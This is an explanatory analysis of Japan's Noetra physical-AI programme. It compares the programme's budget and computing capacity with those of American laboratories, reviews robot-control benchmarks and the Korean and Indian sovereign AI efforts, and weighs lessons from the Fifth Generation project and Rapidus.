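| Anthropic, computing, at the rate of the third quarter | 40 |
| OpenAI, computing planned for 2026 | 50 |

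These figures exaggerate the gap, because the American companies also run their models for paying customers and Noetra does not. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that research and development took most of Anthropic's 8.9 billion dollar computing bill in the first half of the year, while serving customers took less than a third. Research and development therefore cost at least 4.5 billion dollars in six months, or 9 billion a year at that rate. This annual figure is the fairest one to compare with Noetra's, and it is almost four times the programme's first-year budget and about seven times its five-year average under the original estimate.

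Even this comparison is rough. The programme's money also has to cover wages, construction and AIST's research, while Anthropic's figure covers only computing and infrastructure. Noetra will buy chips that should work for years, so its early spending looks high relative to the computing it gets in those first years. Neither figure measures work on robots. Anthropic and OpenAI spend most of their money on models for language and software, and nobody outside Google knows how much its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, spends on robotics.

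Reports about losses are even less suitable. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) gives the amount by which OpenAI's cash payments exceed its receipts, and a company with higher sales could spend more than OpenAI and still burn less. OpenAI spent 34 billion dollars in total in 2025 and had 13 billion in revenue, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss in a recent quarter at 13.5 billion dollars and Anthropic's at 567 million, but that difference is little evidence of which company does more research.

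A comparison with Anthropic's past is more encouraging for Noetra. Anthropic spent only 433 million dollars on computing in 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It spent 2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, about as much as Noetra and AIST have for their first year. The programme's budget is therefore similar to that of a leading laboratory about two years ago, and it can buy faster chips than that laboratory could.

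The gap in computing capacity is wider than the gap in research money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an older Nvidia GPU used as a yardstick. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million at the end of 2025. The data centre that Noetra hopes to open in 2028 would equal roughly 100,000, based on SoftBank's performance figures for Sakai.

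### How well do rival models control robots?

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. The company said that in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded in 96% of its attempts. The location matters as much as the success rate because METI expects factories to give Japan its advantage, and a foreign laboratory is already testing its models in one.

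A success rate of 96% is still too low for a robot to work unattended. At two parts a minute, it would fail about five times an hour, and a person would have to correct each failure. The result also covers only one kind of job, and a robot that packs parts reliably may be no use for fitting a cable or replacing a worn cutter.

General-purpose language models are improving at the same work without specialising in it. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%. The simulation also leaves out much of what makes real handling difficult, such as oil, wear and parts that arrive at the wrong angle, so the 61% is not comparable with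 Google's 96%.

The simulated test suggests that the general models on which OpenAI spends tens of billions of dollars come with some ability to control robots. Noetra therefore competes with that spending too, even though it does not aim to build a rival to ChatGPT.

AgiBot, a Shanghai company that makes humanoid robots, is one of the leading Chinese developers. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), a paper by its researchers and academic partners, describes a set of robot recordings and a model called GO-1. About 100 real robots recorded more than a million movements for 217 tasks, totalling almost 3,000 hours. GO-1 succeeded in more than 60% of attempts at complex tasks on real robots, 32% better than an earlier model. These results date from March 2025, so AgiBot's current models are probably better.

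The amount of data is within Japan's reach. Kawasaki, Yaskawa and Fanuc plan to record about 5,000 hours of factory handwork under GENIAC. But AgiBot had built its 5,000th robot by December 2025, and each one it sells could provide more recordings. Japan has hardly started towards its target of 350,000 AI robots by 2030.

### What would Noetra have to match by 2030?

A factory manager will want to know how often the robot fails at the plant's own tasks, how long it takes to learn a new task, and what computer it needs beside it. NEDO's final target leaves these out.

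If Google halved its failure rate every year, the 4% of 2026 would become 0.25% in 2030, or one failure in 400 parts. At two parts a minute, a person would have to step in about once every three hours and twenty minutes. Progress could be slower, because the last failures tend to have unusual causes. Even so, a Japanese model that reached today's 96% in 2030 would probably be far behind. Atom, the GENIAC project building a humanoid, aims for 90% on its own trained tasks by September 2029. Those tasks may be harder than packing car parts, but the target already looks modest.

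Noetra does not need to beat Google everywhere. Google does not publish the weights of its Gemini models, so a manufacturer that refuses to depend on an outside supplier may rule them out however well they perform. For that customer, the main rivals are Nvidia's open models, Cosmos and GR00T. Noetra's model would have to outperform these models after the same training on the customer's data. AIST could test this every year with a few robots and a fixed set of factory tasks. NEDO has not settled on its benchmarks, so it could still adopt this test.

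### South Korea and India

Other governments have spent much less and have already produced models. South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 for its sovereign AI project, with a budget of about 530 billion won (some 390 million dollars). The ministry provided GPUs, data and help with hiring, and planned to drop the weakest teams about every six months. It wanted a model that performed at least 95% as well as the leading foreign ones.

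The ministry made its first cut in January 2026, five months after the start, eliminating NC AI and Naver Cloud, which belongs to the country's largest internet company. It judged that Naver's model was not independent enough because it reused a vision component trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, all having published models, which ranged from about 100 billion to more than 500 billion parameters. The ministry then added the start-up Motif Technologies as a fourth team to fill a vacant place.

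The Korean method let the government compare teams working under the same conditions, and it led to a public decision to stop funding one of the country's most famous companies. But each team received only a fraction of an already small budget, and the losing teams had used months of public computing time. The Korean models also mainly handle language, and five separate teams could not each have afforded to collect robot data on a large scale.

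India has spread its money more widely still. In March 2024 its cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (about 1.25 billion dollars) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. That is about a fifth of the original estimate for Noetra and AIST, and it also pays for training, start-ups and public datasets. The mission gives many developers cheap access to a shared pool of GPUs. It selected Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, as its first model developer in April 2025 and gave it access to 4,096 H100s. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two language models it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

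Sarvam took about ten months from selection to release. Noetra has nine, or about seven from the planned signing of its contract. The Indian and Korean results make METI's first deadline look reasonable, but they also weaken any claim that a Japanese language model needs hundreds of billions of yen. Any justification for Japan's much larger budget lies in the later models for images, sound and physical space, which neither the Indian nor the Korean programme has yet matched.

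### What have smaller Japanese budgets produced?

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up that has invested in Noetra, released a 30-billion-parameter language model called Namazu Small on 25 November 2026. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026), the company started from a foreign model, the pre-trained version of Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Nano, and did all the further training itself, with support from GENIAC.

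Sakana AI compared the result with two finished Nvidia models on 25 tests. One was the same size and the other, Nemotron 3 Super, was four times as large. The table shows simple averages of the scores Sakana AI published.

| Kind of test | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron 3 Super | Namazu Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, mostly with web search (9 tests) | 49 | 55 | 60 |
| Using supplied documents and following instructions (8 tests) | 54 | 56 | 67 |
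| Knowledge (8 tests) | 48 | 58 | 53 |
| All 25 | 50 | 56 | 60 |

Further training improved the model's skills much more than its knowledge. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, its score rose from 29.3 to 73.5. On a test of short factual questions in Japanese, which the model had to answer without searching, its score fell from 9.2 to 8.0, while the larger Nvidia model scored 24.9. Sakana AI chose and ran the tests itself, and none of them involves a robot. The results are still relevant to Noetra, because METI wants it to add knowledge of how machines behave. A small team can teach an existing model to work in a new way quite cheaply, but it has more trouble adding knowledge that the original developer left out.

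At a symposium in Tokyo on 26 October, Sakana AI's chief scientist, Takuya Akiba, announced Sawara, a series of language models that the company will pre-train itself (Sakana AI, 2026). EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) reports that the company planned to start training the small version in December and publish the weights in spring 2027. A larger version is to follow. Sakana AI's last funding round raised 200 million dollars, about 8% of the programme's budget for fiscal 2026, and that money has to support the whole business.

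Sakana AI's foundation model, Sawara, has aims close to Noetra's. Chief executive David Ha said the company had planned it with physical AI, manufacturing and industry in mind, though he sees a more immediate need in security work, according to Faisal (2026) in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*. Ha also conceded that one domestic model would not end Japan's reliance on foreign AI. The company has not disclosed Sawara's size or design, so it may be a modest model.

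Its timing is still useful because Noetra's first model is due at about the same time. NEDO's reviewers should be able to compare two new Japanese models, only one of which has a large state budget.

A third example is Preferred Networks, whose PLaMo models, unlike Namazu Small, did not start from a foreign model. Sacra's *Sakana Evolutionary Model Merge Advantage*, an analysis on an investor research site, says Preferred Networks adapts a single base model for finance, translation and other uses. The release of the latest version, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, shows that a Japanese developer can bring its own model to market without a programme of Noetra's size. Its low price is weak evidence of low development costs, since a company can sell at a loss to win business.

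Preferred Networks is also moving towards robotics independently of Noetra. Asia Times reports that it plans tests with Toyota after launching its next AI processors in 2027. In June, it formed an alliance with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Japan's largest defence contractor. Both projects will draw on some of the expertise that the company is lending to Noetra.

These companies show that 200 million dollars can pay for a useful language model in Japanese, but not yet that it can pay for a world model. Video takes far more computing than text, and better training methods do not reduce the cost of recording robots.

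### The Fifth Generation project and Rapidus

METI's predecessor, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, started a similar programme in 1982, when Japanese firms mostly followed American designs. The Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. It ran for ten years and cost between 50 and 60 billion yen, which, without adjusting for inflation, is about a seventh of what METI has budgeted for Noetra and AIST in one year.

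The organisation closely resembled Noetra's. Eight electronics companies lent researchers to a new institute, ICOT. Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, came from a state laboratory that later became part of AIST. Seven of the eight companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC, Oki, Sharp and Toshiba) are now investors in Noetra.

ICOT met many of its technical goals. It built machines that divided logical reasoning among up to 512 processors, along with the programming language to run them. But hardly anyone wanted the machines, because ordinary computers had become fast enough to run the same kinds of program and could run everything else as well. In June 1992 Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times that the ministry was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project did train a generation of Japanese computer scientists, which was one of its aims.

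The comparison with ICOT fails on the technology. ICOT chose a design that few others used, so it had to build almost everything itself. Noetra will use the same chips and broadly the same methods as its foreign rivals, and can copy whatever they publish. It is more likely to end up with a decent model released after better ones than with a curiosity.

Rapidus, a chipmaker that eight Japanese companies founded in 2022, resembles Noetra more closely in its funding and politics. It aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips, among the most advanced in the world, in Hokkaido from 2027, using technology from the American company IBM. Japan had no factory that could make chips nearly as advanced. The eight founders, which included SoftBank Corp., Sony and NEC, invested only 7.3 billion yen in total.

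The state has paid almost all of Rapidus's costs. Its support began with 70 billion yen in 2022, and by November 2025 METI planned to bring the total to about 2.9 trillion yen by the end of fiscal 2027. The increase was expected, since Rapidus had said early on that it would need around 5 trillion yen. In July 2025 the company showed its first working 2-nanometre transistors. In February 2026 it announced 167.6 billion yen in funding from 32 companies, more than 20 times what its founders had contributed. Rapidus has yet to prove that it can make 2-nanometre chips in large numbers, cheaply and with few defects.

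Rapidus's experience suggests that private money may follow once a company has something to show, which would help Noetra, whose 44 investors have put in about 1 billion yen. It also suggests that the state finds it hard to stop funding a project after the first large payments. But a chip factory earns almost nothing until its whole process works, so stopping halfway wastes nearly everything spent on it. Noetra, by contrast, is supposed to release a usable model every year, and NEDO could end the project and still give those models to Japanese companies.

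### The case that it is too small and too slow

Rich Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. If this holds for robots, a company with 27,500 GPUs and excellent factory knowledge will lose to one with a million GPUs and ordinary knowledge. The language models that can already steer a simulated humanoid are some evidence for his view.

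The gap is also growing. Anthropic's computing expense is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You. Under the original estimate, the programme's budget falls to an average of about 950 million dollars a year over the four years after fiscal 2026. Even if Anthropic froze its spending at the third-quarter rate, it would go from about 17 times the programme's annual budget to about 42 times. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised its long-term plan for computing from 600 billion to 856 billion dollars between February and July 2026. The increase alone is about 40 times the trillion yen that Japan expects to spend.

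Noetra's schedule may be a bigger problem than its funding. Ha told the American broadcaster CNBC that foundation models are among the fastest-depreciating assets in human history, according to 杨 (2026) in *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产*. A model that took years to plan could lose most of its value within months of its release. Noetra's most distinctive model is due in March 2031, more than four years after Google tested a humanoid on a car production line.

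Rivals can also pay to collect the kind of data that Japan considers its own strength. Generalist AI, an American robotics start-up, announced in November 2025 that it had trained a model called GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of recordings of real objects being handled, and that it was adding 10,000 hours a week. If each hour cost 50 dollars in wages, the recordings would have cost 13.5 million dollars, less than 1% of Noetra's first-year budget. At that rate, a company could record a great deal of factory work without help from Japanese manufacturers.

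### The case that a narrow aim makes the money less important

Supporters can accept all these figures and still argue that Noetra has a different aim from its rivals. It needs a model that captures how machines and physical objects behave, and that other companies can shrink to fit a robot. It has no chatbot users to serve, and its model does not need to write software or prove theorems. Much of the spending in the United States pays for abilities that a welding robot will not use.

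Rapid depreciation can also help a latecomer, because when a model's value falls, so does the cost of building another like it. Ha has drawn the same conclusion, telling CNBC that training from scratch is becoming feasible even for a company like his, which deliberately avoided it for three years. At the Tokyo symposium he argued that adding ever more computing and data is not the only way forward, because intelligence comes from constraints. He described an experiment with a simulated walking robot in which the software produced a small machine that walked like an insect when he limited its size and energy, but a giant with no brain that fell over towards the goal when he did not. Ha sells low-cost AI, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, and the experiment is more relevant to designing robots than to training large models.

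Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of world models who advises Sakana AI, gave the example of planning a trip from Tokyo to Paris at the same event. The traveller thinks of a taxi, the airport and check-in, without simulating the movement of a hand reaching for the phone. A world model that predicted only the important steps would need much less computing than one that generated every frame of a video. If Noetra's researchers made this work for factory tasks, they could offset part of their disadvantage in hardware, although foreign laboratories have access to the same published research.

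The best argument that the programme can keep up rests on data that cannot be collected by filming people. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots will not learn skilled handwork from video, because human hands depend on a rich sense of touch that video does not capture. Video also omits heat, vibration and tool wear. In one week a start-up can film 10,000 hours of people moving objects, but it cannot quickly produce the years of machine records that Japanese factories already hold.

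This reply holds only if the companies hand over their data and Noetra keeps a narrow focus. So far the companies have promised very little. Noetra also plans to leave the physical data until last, after the kinds of model in which foreign developers are strongest. By then it will have spent most of its money on models that others already offer.

A harder objection is that the special data belongs to the factories, which do not need Noetra to use it. Fanuc could already train Nvidia's Cosmos on its own records and keep the benefit. The data justifies a Japanese foundation model only if a model trained on heat, force and vibration from the beginning performs clearly better than a foreign one trained on them later. No one has published that comparison for factory machines. Noetra could run a small version now, using rented computers and records from one or two willing investors, instead of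 waiting for the data centre to open in 2028. A clear win would be the best answer to complaints about the size of the budget. If Noetra's model clearly lost, METI would have a reason to spend the remaining money on adapting other developers' models.
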